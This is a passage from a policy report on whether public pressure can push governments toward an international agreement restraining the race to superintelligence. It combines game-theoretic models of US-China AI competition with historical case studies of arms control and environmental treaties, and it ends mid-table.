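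Aaronson and Moreno then looked for evidence that the comments had changed anything. Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure as the draft, although the ministry told the researchers that it had carefully analysed and used the comments. The American report did not explain how comments had influenced it. Australia did best. It held meetings as well as collecting submissions, and published a response that linked some of its plans to particular suggestions. Aaronson and Moreno still judged that none of the three governments was truly responsive.

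A consultation collects arguments, so one good comment can be worth more than a thousand copies of the same letter. Officials may also use comments without saying so. Many of those who wrote to the American government wanted AI models to remain open, and its report in July 2024 recommended against restricting them at that time. The comments may not have influenced that recommendation, but they do show that people who write in may want fewer limits on AI. None of the three consultations was about an international agreement, so they gave the public no chance to ask for one.

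### China without competitive elections

Chinese citizens cannot vote out their national leaders, so public opinion cannot shape foreign policy through national elections. Leaders can still respond to public opinion, because the Communist Party wants to avoid unrest and to look like a strong defender of the country. A London School of Economics blog (LSE, 2022) describes a long-held view among China specialists that the country's leaders are under great pressure at home to act tough abroad. Social media has added to this pressure, since nationalist anger can spread quickly online despite censorship.

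There is good evidence that Chinese officials respond to public pressure on domestic matters. In an experiment published in 2016, Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent online requests for help with welfare payments to more than 2,000 county governments. About a third responded. Counties were more likely to respond when the writer threatened to organise a protest or complain to higher officials. In November 2022, people in several cities protested against China's strict COVID-19 rules, and within weeks the government dropped most of them. The rules were also hurting the economy and failing to stop the virus, so the protests probably weren't the only reason.

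The evidence on foreign policy is weaker. *Assessing Public Opinion's Influence on Foreign Policy* examined five cases of China's conduct in the South and East China Seas since 2007 and found that popular nationalism had little to do with its more assertive behaviour. Yet Chinese diplomats routinely cite public opinion as a reason they can't make concessions, according to Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*. In Putnam's terms, they are claiming that China has a small win-set.

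Foreign governments have reason to doubt Beijing's claims about public pressure, because it can partly choose how much pressure it faces. It allowed large anti-American protests in 1999, after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but prevented them in 2001, after a Chinese fighter jet collided with an American spy plane. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* (Chubb, 2024) surveyed 799 international affairs experts in nine countries, and a large majority still thought Chinese public opinion would be a significant factor in a crisis involving their own country. But displays of Chinese anger generally moved the experts towards policies that Beijing would not want.

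Even if the Chinese government responded to public opinion, it would have little reason to seek an AI treaty, since Lundgren and Tallberg found that Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones. Campaigners would also struggle to change those views. A group like PauseAI could not organise openly in China, and since 2017 foreign charities working there have had to register with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor.

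Experts have easier access to China's leaders than the public does. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher, gave a lecture to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. At the same session Xi Jinping called for systems to give early warning of AI risks and respond to emergencies. Xi may have held that view before the lecture, but foreigners who want to influence the Chinese government on AI safety probably have a better chance of doing so through the scientists who advise it than through the Chinese public.

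## How fear of a shared loss can turn a race into an agreement

Whether a government wants an AI agreement depends partly on what it expects its rival to do. Tristan Harris told Democracy Now! in October 2026 that the AI race changes once each side fears a loss for everyone more than losing to its rival. One way to check this claim is with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

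### Two countries and three levels of risk

Suppose two countries each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. Leaving catastrophes aside, a country gets 10 points if it races alone and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Each gets 5 if both hold back, and 3 if both race, because racing is expensive and neither gains a clear lead.

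Each country would lose 100 points in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. The probability of a catastrophe is p1 if one country races and p2 if both do. To allow for the risk, we subtract 100 times the probability from each payoff. For example, if p1 is 1%, a country that races alone gets 10 − 1 = 9. The table shows one country's payoffs at three levels of risk. All the numbers are invented.

| Risk | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
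|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (p1 = 1%, p2 = 2%) | 5 | 9 | −1 | 1 |
| Medium (p1 = 6%, p2 = 8%) | 5 | 4 | −6 | −5 |
| High (p1 = 6%, p2 = 10%) | 5 | 4 | −6 | −7 |

When the risk is low, each country races whatever the other does. A country that races gets 9 rather than 5 if its rival holds back, and 1 rather than −1 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 5 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

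At medium risk, a country does better by holding back if its rival does too (5 rather than 4), but better by racing if its rival races (−5 rather than −6). This is an assurance game, in which each side's best choice depends on whether it trusts the other to hold back. Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the real race to superintelligence has this structure, and call it a trust dilemma.

When the risk is high, each country holds back whatever its rival does. Holding back gets it 5 rather than 4 if its rival also holds back, and −6 rather than −7 if its rival races.

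Two conditions separate these cases:

- A country holds back when its rival does if 100 × p1 > 5.
- A country holds back even when its rival races if 100 × (p2 − p1) > 3.

In the first, the danger of racing alone has to outweigh the 5 extra points for winning. In the second, the danger a country *adds* by joining a race has to outweigh the 3 points it gives up by staying out.

Harris's comparison leaves out how little one country can reduce the shared risk by staying out of the race. At medium risk, each country loses 8 points to expected catastrophe if both race, and only 3 points from staying out. The shared loss is therefore already the greater fear. But staying out removes only 2 of the 8 points, less than the 3 it loses, so each country would still race if it expected the other to. Even if one racer created a 50% chance of catastrophe, the other country would join in if that raised the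 chance only to 52%. A large shared fear can therefore make an agreement possible, but it doesn't guarantee one.

Fear reduces how much trust an agreement needs. At medium risk, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the probabilities of catastrophe rose to 7% and 9%, that threshold would fall to about 33%.

An agreement also serves a different purpose at each level of risk. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Harris proposed that countries set "clear red lines" instead of racing. At low risk, these would need penalties, because a country gains 4 points by breaking them while its rival obeys. At medium risk, they would mainly need to reassure each country that the other will hold back. At high risk, both countries would hold back without them.

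### Pressure on one government or both

In this game, public pressure acts as a political penalty for racing. Suppose the risk is low, but voters would punish a government that raced, so that it would lose 5 points. Racing alone would then earn it 4 points instead of 9, and racing together would earn each government −4 instead of 1. If both governments face this penalty, each does better by holding back, whatever the other does, and each ends up with 5 points rather than 1. Their leaders do not have to trust each other or change their minds about the danger.

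If only one government is under pressure from voters, it still holds back, but its rival races. The pressure lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1%, but the country with the worried voters gets −1, which is worse than the 1 it would have got from racing, while its rival gets 9. JD Vance had this outcome in mind when he said that China might not pause too.

Weak pressure in both countries can have a similar result. With a penalty of 3 points, each government would race only if it expected the other to hold back, so one of them would probably end up racing alone.

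One-sided pressure works much better at medium risk. A political penalty of just over 1 point for racing makes the first government hold back no matter what its rival does. The rival knows this and prefers the 5 points from holding back to the 4 from racing, so voters in one country can end the race in both.

But the rival has to believe that the public pressure is real and will last. Chinese leaders have reason to doubt an American negotiator who says that few deals could win approval at home, but they can read American polls and election results themselves. They can also see that American policy may change with the next president. A film that creates common knowledge among Americans would help only if people in Beijing noticed its effect.

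In this game, public pressure is neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation. Frightened leaders can hold back without it, and pressure on one government may give the other the lead. It changes the outcome when leaders think the risk is low and both face strong pressure, or when they think the risk is medium and at least one does.

Public pressure is likely to be much stronger in the United States than in China, because Americans are more worried about AI and Chinese citizens can't vote out their leaders. If so, the effect of an American campaign depends heavily on how dangerous China's leaders already think a race would be.

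### The May 2026 moratorium model

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a more detailed model to test the common view that a moratorium on superintelligence would go against a country's self-interest. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban. They make these assumptions:

- Two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that pauses can still reach superintelligence first, and would do so safely.
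- If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI. The loser's AI does not matter.
- Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Loss of control costs both states C.
- Racing improves a state's chance of winning. It improves it less when there is more uncertainty, σ, about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

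If two equally capable states both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one of them races instead, its chance rises to 82% when σ is 0.1. Whether this is worthwhile depends on C. Writing r for the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, a state should pause if its rival pauses when

C > (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × r − 1

and should pause even if its rival races when

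C > (0.85 × W ÷ 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × r − 1

For equal rivals, the formulas give these thresholds for C:

| Setting | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller prize for winning (W = 0.7), σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all (W = 1), σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. Most people would surely consider human extinction more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, so two leaders who accepted the 15% risk would have reason to pause together. Roussel and colleagues nevertheless think there is limited room for a moratorium now. Presumably few leaders believe the risk is that high.

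The last row suggests that rapid progress in AI may frighten people, but it also makes them more certain that someone can build superintelligence, which increases the temptation to race.

In the model, the country that is behind is also harder to persuade. Suppose one state would have an 80% chance of winning if both made the same choice, with the other assumptions unchanged from the first row. The leader should join a mutual pause if C is above about 0.04, but its rival should join only if C is above about 3.1, because a pause preserves the leader's advantage. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) made a similar complaint in Chinese state media, describing the real motive for the American calls as "maintaining market dominance".

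Roussel and colleagues bring in public perception only after the equations, in which C is a fixed number that both states know. They argue that governments act on how harmful they *think* losing control would be, and that this perceived harm is rising. Their evidence includes the open letters of 2023, a poll that year in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and the AI safety institutes that governments then set up.

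This part of the argument is weaker than the mathematics. C measures how bad a catastrophe would be, while a poll about concern also reflects how likely people think it is. Someone can regard extinction as the worst possible outcome and not worry about it if they think it is unlikely. Most of the evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. It includes President Biden's order on AI safety, which President Trump has since revoked. Little of the evidence concerns China, whose leaders would also have to see the danger.

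The model also doesn't explain how voters' fears reach a government, since it treats each country as a single decision maker. It could include voters' pressure as a penalty for racing, as in the simpler game. For example, if C is 1, equal rivals race under the first row's assumptions, but a political penalty equal to 22% of the value of a win, imposed on both governments, would make each pause whatever the other did.

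Other models support the conclusion that enough shared danger can make restraint stable. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), compares the harm from a risky race with the benefit of being first. Suppose coming first is worth 100 points more than coming second, and a cautious country has a 20% chance of beating a reckless one. Racing against a cautious rival then raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%, which is worth 30 points. If the expected loss from catastrophe is above 30 points, the countries can settle on joint caution.

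Abraham and colleagues assume that a single racer creates the full danger, so joining a race adds nothing to the risk. Under that assumption, no level of fear makes a country hold back once it expects its rival to race. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that risks that build up over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

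### Disagreement about the danger

These models mostly assume that both governments see the same risk. If they don't, one sceptical government is enough to prevent joint restraint. In the simple game, suppose American leaders think the risk is high and Chinese leaders think it is low. The United States then holds back and China races, just as if only the American government faced public pressure. If American leaders instead think the risk is medium, they race too because they expect China to race.

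Governments may also disagree about what is at stake in the race. *Let’s compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) quotes Trump as saying in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", and Scott Bessent as saying there was "no day after tomorrow" if China won. Fear of such a loss makes an agreement harder but doesn't rule one out. If the payoff from holding back alone were −8 before risk instead of 0, a country at medium risk would have to be 90% confident that its rival would also hold back, rather than 50%, but it would still prefer joint restraint to racing alone.

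A philosophy teacher makes the same point in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online post. In the post's model, a country prefers a joint pause to racing alone if

chance of doom > value of winning ÷ (value of winning + cost of doom)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the chance of doom has to exceed only 10% for deterrence to work. This threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. The post is a reply to Hunter Ash, who wrote that deterrence could not work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". Ash would be right only if doom were no worse than winning is good.

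However, a leader might value winning far more than the post assumes. One reader commented that, for a leader personally, superintelligence could mean living almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age.

Leaders may also think AI is dangerous only when someone else builds it. Suppose each government puts the risk from its own AI at 1% and the risk from its rival's at 10%. It would then race alone if it could, for 9 points rather than 5. If its rival raced, it would race too, hoping to finish first with the system it considers safer. Fear of AI would encourage the race. Campaigners therefore need people to believe that superintelligence is dangerous even when their own country builds it.

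Dario Amodei's position depends partly on this question. In November 2026, he wrote that AI development should slow down but that stopping it would be undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

### Undetected cheating

A country in an assurance game needs to know what its rival is doing. If it could never detect a secret project, its confidence that the rival was cooperating might remain below 50%, however frightened both governments were. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any agreement would be unstable because a country could break out of it too easily, and a lead of a few months might become permanent.

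In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) accepts that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is constrained, but she doesn't think this confidence requires trust. She proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) made verification central to MIRI's draft treaty because each side needs that confidence.

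Secrecy also weakens public pressure, because voters can punish only what they find out about. In the low-risk game, a political penalty of 5 points deters a government from racing alone only if voters are more than 80% likely to discover the race. Journalists and employees are more likely to expose a secret project in the United States than in China, so secrecy would make public pressure even more one-sided.

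Abraham and colleagues show that countries that deal with each other repeatedly may cooperate for fear that cheating would restart the race. But this threat works only while the decisive breakthrough seems far away. If a breakthrough could come within months, a cheater might win before anyone retaliated.

A milder agreement may need less trust. Amodei argued that slowing AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Suppose a country that slowed down while its rival raced got 2 points instead of 0, before accounting for risk. At medium risk, it would then slow down even if it didn't trust its rival. This assumes a partial slowdown removes as much danger as a full one, which seems optimistic.

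### More than two racers

Agreement becomes harder as the number of rivals grows. Suppose one country racing would spoil an agreement, and a country will hold back only if it is at least 50% confident that nobody else is racing. If each rival is independently 80% likely to hold back, the country can be 80% confident with one rival and 51% confident with three. With four rivals, its confidence falls to 41%, so it races.

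Roussel and colleagues model two states because the necessary computing power and talent are highly concentrated. They expect that more racers would leave less room for a moratorium. Even with two countries, several companies compete within each.

Anthropic's policy shows how a company can hold back more when its competitors have to do the same. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

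A national law of this kind would not bind China, but an international agreement would then depend on fewer separate decisions. A president who can't control American companies can't credibly promise that they will slow down. Public pressure for domestic regulation could therefore make an international agreement easier to reach, even if voters never ask for one.

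## What earlier treaties owed to public pressure

In a simple model of an AI race, public pressure can lead two governments to an agreement, but frightened governments can also reach one without it. Earlier treaties offer some evidence on whether real governments have needed public pressure to agree.

Studying only treaties that followed big protests would be misleading. Suppose people protested about ten international dangers, and governments signed treaties on three of them. Someone who looked only at those three would find a protest before every treaty and miss the seven that failed. A fair test also needs treaties that governments reached under little pressure, and campaigns that ended in a weak treaty or none. Even then, a handful of famous cases can't show how often pressure works.

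### The nuclear freeze campaign

AI campaigners often look back to the 1980s, when huge protests against nuclear weapons preceded the 1987 US-Soviet missile treaty. The main American campaign began with Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher. In 1979, leading peace groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons whether or not the Soviet Union did. Forsberg urged them to ask both countries to stop, predicting that "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you" (Wittner, *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*).

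Americans liked deals in which both superpowers gave something up, but never came to support disarming alone, according to Gassert, Geiger and Wentker in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*. On 12 June 1982, nearly a million people marched in New York against nuclear weapons. That autumn, a proposal for both superpowers to freeze their nuclear arsenals was on the ballot in ten states and many cities, which together held about a third of the electorate. It passed in nine of the states. Across five polls in 1983, an average of 72% of people supported the freeze and 20% opposed it.

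The nuclear freeze campaign never achieved a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a resolution for one in May 1983, but the Senate defeated a similar resolution. The Democrats adopted the freeze for the 1984 election, and President Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 of the 50 states. Journalists lost interest after 1983, and the movement dwindled. Millions of Americans must have supported the freeze but not cared about it enough to vote against Reagan.

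### How the protests affected Reagan

Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said in 1999 that White House officials had seen the campaign for a nuclear freeze as a threat to Congress's support for new weapons and to the president's re-election. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, reports that McFarlane ran a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies to fight the campaign. He told the officials and their deputies to each make at least four public appearances in the next 30 days. This is good evidence that the White House felt public pressure, although McFarlane was speaking long after the event.

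At first the Reagan administration tried to defeat the campaign. Wittner argues that it also changed its policy, beginning with Europe. The largest protests were there, because the United States planned to station new missiles in Western Europe from late 1983 to counter Soviet ones. The West German government, which was losing supporters to the peace movement, lobbied Reagan during 1981 for the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel the new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Reagan made that offer in November.

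Reagan later wrote that the offer "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe". One of his officials, Richard Burt, joked to a peace campaigner that the government had taken the idea from the protesters' banners.

Public pressure had produced the zero option, but the offer may not have been sincere. Some of its backers expected Moscow to refuse it. Thomas Graham, then a senior arms control official, said its purpose was to make sure the talks failed and the missiles were deployed. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, admitted she had gone along with it in the same hope.

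Congress gave Reagan another reason to negotiate. It paid for only 50 of the 200 long-range MX missiles he wanted, and senators expected a serious attempt at arms control in return. McFarlane said that to get the money "you had to have an arms control policy worthy of the name". The 1984 election added to the pressure. Richard Wirthlin, who drafted Reagan's re-election plan, recalled that the public's fear of nuclear war was "a huge vulnerability" and that the campaign thought that summer that the Democrat, Walter Mondale, was close enough to catch up. Reagan's landslide in November suggests the campaign was too anxious, but it made its decisions before it knew the result.

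The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf makes a more limited case in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998). He compared American decisions on arms talks across the Cold War and reports that protest was a significant source of decisions to seek talks on long-range weapons, even after allowing for other factors. There were few such decisions, so the statistics need support from historical evidence.

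Twenty years later, Knopf summarized how protest had affected each stage of an agreement in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018).

1. Before talks begin, protest can put arms control on the agenda. Reagan's administration had meant to finish building new weapons first, and the freeze campaign made it negotiate earlier than it intended.
2. Once serious talks are under way, protest has little influence on the details.
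3. When a treaty needs ratifying, campaigners can help a president to get it through the Senate.

Knopf credits the freeze movement with much less influence than Wittner does, though he marched with it as a student and might have been inclined to think well of it. His account also fits the timing better.

### Why Gorbachev accepted

The timing of the INF Treaty is odd if protest was its main cause. The talks on European missiles collapsed in November 1983, when the protests were near their height. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty four years later, after the movement had faded. The most obvious change in between was that Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985.

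Gorbachev also made most of the concessions. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) describes two of them. He stopped insisting that a deal on these missiles had to wait for one on long-range weapons and missile defence, and he agreed to scrap the Oka, a new missile that his generals badly wanted to keep. Under the treaty the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

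Soviet thinking had begun to change years earlier, among soldiers rather than protesters. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* describes secret military studies from 1968 and 1972. Soviet war plans assumed that troops would advance 150 kilometres a day across Europe. The studies found that after nuclear strikes the troops could not advance even 50, and that radiation would kill most of them. When Gorbachev proposed in January 1986 to abolish all nuclear weapons by the end of the century, he was using a plan from his General Staff. The plan's drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse, just as some American officials had expected Moscow to refuse the zero option.

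Wittner's best evidence that protest influenced Gorbachev comes from a meeting of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, on 26 February 1987. Gorbachev decided at the meeting to negotiate on the European missiles separately, and said, "This will be our response to public opinion." The notes of the meeting, in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, make the decision look less like a concession to the peace movement. The Soviet Union was resuming nuclear tests after a pause of a year and a half, and Gorbachev wanted good news to offset that. Yegor Ligachev, another member, promised that "we would win a lot in public opinion".

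Gorbachev did not have to worry about voters. The public opinion he had in mind was largely foreign, and he was competing with Washington for it. Evidently, a government without competitive elections can still respond to the public in other countries when it wants to look better than its rival.

Gorbachev also wanted a bigger treaty on long-range weapons while Reagan was still in office. His adviser Alexander Yakovlev had just argued in a memo that he would have to sign the smaller treaty quickly to have any chance of getting the bigger one. Savranskaya and Blanton think this was the argument that persuaded him.

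### Missiles and Reagan's own beliefs

Many American conservatives credit the treaty to Reagan's military build-up. George H. W. Bush said in 1992 that the government had ignored the freeze campaigners, relied on strength, and been proved right. The broad version of this argument is weak. *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) quotes Gorbachev as saying that his side was not afraid of Reagan's planned missile shield. It also quotes his aide Anatoly Chernyaev as saying that the American build-up may have played no role in Soviet decisions, though it concedes that other Soviet officials said the opposite.

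The argument is much stronger for the Pershing II, one of the new American missiles in West Germany, which could reach Soviet targets in under 15 minutes. Gorbachev called it "a gun pressed to our temple", and the treaty removed it. The historian Stephan Kieninger points out that NATO had planned this approach since 1979, when it offered to negotiate and threatened to deploy missiles in the same decision.

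It is harder to credit the peace movement with the INF Treaty because the movement tried to keep the Pershing II out of Europe. If it had succeeded, the United States would have had less to trade. An activist who wrote in The Nation that the movement deserved credit for the treaty also recalled speaking to a Green Party conference in Germany soon after the agreement, where many delegates were confused by it.

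Reagan may have needed less pressure than his officials did. He hated nuclear weapons and wanted to talk to Soviet leaders from his first days in office, according to *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War*. When some of his advisers wanted to dismiss Gorbachev's abolition plan as a publicity stunt, he overruled them. By 1987 he also badly needed a success, because his staff had been caught selling arms to Iran and passing the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua.

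Even in Reagan's own words, his beliefs are hard to separate from the political pressure on him. In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. He had wanted this all along, but here he tied proposing it to the politics of arms control. Knopf suggests that the freeze campaign helped to bring out his desire to eliminate nuclear weapons.

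Public opinion did help remove one late obstacle to the INF Treaty, in West Germany. The Soviet Union demanded that the country give up its own 72 ageing Pershing IA missiles. Chancellor Helmut Kohl told parliament in June 1987 that these had never been part of the talks, but he gave them up on 26 August. He also faced pressure from abroad, but Gassert, in *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace*, argues that voters and his coalition partners mattered more. The peace movement had fallen apart by then, but it had helped turn the public against such weapons. This is an exception to Knopf's rule that the public has little say over the details.

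The protests probably got the Americans to negotiate sooner and led to the offer that became the treaty. But the treaty also depended on Gorbachev, who had military and economic reasons to accept, and on a US president who wanted to agree. It might well have happened without the freeze campaign, but probably not without Gorbachev.

The treaty removed the missiles but covered only 3–4% of the two countries' nuclear weapons. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it. The withdrawal drew only a brief outcry, as Gassert and colleagues note, so the public that had marched against the missiles did little to save the treaty.

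### Fallout, spray cans and landmines

There is a stronger case that the campaign against nuclear testing helped bring about a treaty. On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against the bomb, and India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

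In 1957, 63% of Americans told Gallup that they wanted to stop nuclear testing if other countries did too. The next year, scientists and volunteers in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout that the body stores in teeth and bones as if it were calcium. Parents eventually sent in around 300,000 teeth, and the measurements showed that strontium-90 levels had risen with the testing.

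President Dwight Eisenhower had other ideas for arms control and little desire to stop nuclear testing. Knopf finds that protest at home and abroad made Eisenhower's administration give the testing issue priority. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused their tests in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961.

Leaders also had other reasons for signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened them ten months earlier. President John F. Kennedy wanted to keep more countries from getting the bomb, particularly China, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was quarrelling with China and wanted calmer relations with the West. Early letters to Congress were heavily against the treaty, so Kennedy encouraged a citizens' committee to campaign for it. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

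The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. Detecting underground tests might have required inspections, and the two sides could not agree on how many. The Americans wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The public had feared fallout, and most of the pressure faded once most of the fallout was gone.

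Public pressure helped protect the ozone layer less directly. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and in 1978 the US government banned most of those that used CFCs. A few other countries did the same, but the big European producers kept making CFCs.

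The boycotts were long over when governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and the following year the American chemical industry came out in support of an international limit, because it expected more rules at home and wanted its European competitors to be bound too. DuPont, the largest producer, had reason to think it could sell the substitutes. Reagan's economists calculated that the value of preventing skin cancers far exceeded the cost. In September 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs, and later to end it.

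Consumers had therefore helped win a national rule, which gave companies a reason to want a treaty. An American law that slowed AI companies might likewise make them want a treaty that slowed their Chinese competitors too.

Of these treaties, the 1997 landmine ban depended most on campaigners. Six charities started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, when mines were killing or maiming an estimated 26,000 people a year, most of them civilians. More than 1,000 organisations had joined within five years. In January 1997, Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a minefield in Angola in front of the world's press. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, had by then invited governments to negotiate outside the usual United Nations talks, where any country could block a ban. That December, 122 countries signed the treaty.

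The United States, Russia and China did not join the landmine ban. The Americans said they needed mines to defend South Korea. A landmine ban can do a lot of good without the largest armies, because each country that joins stops laying mines, and the stigma the treaty created seems to have discouraged even the United States from using many. But a ban on superintelligence without the United States and China would leave out the countries most likely to build it. Fear can also lead countries to leave such a treaty, as five European countries that border Russia left the landmine ban in 2025 and 2026.

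### Treaties with little public pressure

Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959, with little public campaigning for it. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and some of the claims overlapped. Scientists from the twelve countries had just worked together there successfully during an international research year. The United States invited the other eleven to negotiate, and diplomats held about 60 private meetings in Washington before the final conference. The treaty banned military bases and nuclear explosions, set the territorial claims aside, and allowed each country to inspect any station at any time. Public pressure came mainly from nationalists in Argentina and Chile, who opposed concessions.

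The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a less clear-cut case. Britain proposed a separate treaty on germ weapons in 1968, and President Richard Nixon gave up America's in November 1969. There had been some pressure. In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died near an army testing site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and members of Congress held hearings. Critics also objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Nixon's defence secretary asked for a review partly because of the criticism in Congress.

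But most of the anger was about chemical weapons, and Nixon kept those. He gave up the biological ones because his advisers thought they were of little use to a country with nuclear weapons, and feared that poorer countries could copy them. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who knew Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, made the same case in private. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

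Neither treaty required much of the countries that signed. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention is a harder test of whether treaties need public pressure, because it made governments destroy weapons they owned and open chemical factories to inspectors. They destroyed more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents, finishing in 2023. No mass movement comparable to the freeze campaign demanded this. Iraq's gassing of the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988 had horrified people, but governments feared such attacks themselves, especially after the 1991 Gulf War. The weapons had also lost much of their military appeal, and the US Congress had already ordered the army to destroy most of its old stock.

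### Strong pressure and weak results

Climate change has prompted some of the largest protests in history. Organisers counted more than six million people in the strikes of September 2019. In a United Nations survey of 77 countries in 2024, 80% of respondents wanted their governments to do more about climate change. Yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990, two years before the first climate treaty.

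Scientists and governments started the climate negotiations. The 2015 Paris Agreement requires countries to set targets and report on them, but not to meet them. The biggest protests came after Paris, so they can't have caused it, and they haven't produced a stronger agreement since.

The main obstacle is that cutting emissions affects fuel, jobs and food, so leaders also face pressure against cuts. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that spared developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. In 2018 French protesters in yellow vests forced their government to drop a rise in fuel tax. Emissions might be higher without the climate movement, though nobody can measure by how much, but despite its size the movement has not been enough to make governments accept binding cuts.

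The pressure for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons came mostly from outside the nine countries that have them, and none of the nine has joined. Charities and non-nuclear states promoted the treaty by holding conferences on what a nuclear war would do to people, and 122 countries voted for it. Polls paid for by the treaty's campaigners found majorities for joining in several European countries that rely on American nuclear weapons, but few voters there seem to have cared enough to make their governments join. Knopf notes that supporters never expected the nuclear powers to sign and hoped instead to strengthen the taboo against the weapons. He thinks the conferences may have done more good than the treaty, at least at first, because they taught diplomats what the weapons do.

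### Experts as an alternative cause

Experts were involved in nearly all of these treaties, which suggests another explanation. Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who agree on how a problem works and what to do about it, and whose advice governments trust. *The emergence of cooperation* (2009) argues that an American network of this kind played a key role in creating the idea of nuclear arms control. There had never been a nuclear war to learn from, so leaders relied on the experts' theories about how one might start.

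The idea also had to reach Soviet leaders. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews to trace how groups of scientists and doctors from both sides influenced Soviet arms policy. One was Pugwash, a series of private conferences where Western and Soviet scientists met from 1957. By 1987 Soviet physicists were telling Gorbachev that Reagan's missile shield would not work, which made it easier for him to stop insisting on limits to it.

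Expert influence can replace public pressure, as Meselson's mostly did, but experts and the public often need each other. The scientists in St Louis took the measurements, but they relied on thousands of parents to send in their children's teeth and raise the alarm. Even with a mass movement behind them and decades of broad consensus, climate scientists have not secured the emissions cuts they recommend.

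### Comparing the cases

| Case | Public pressure | Who moved first | Leaders' main reasons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Almost none in favour | Scientists, then the US government | Avoiding a costly rivalry | Binding, with inspections |
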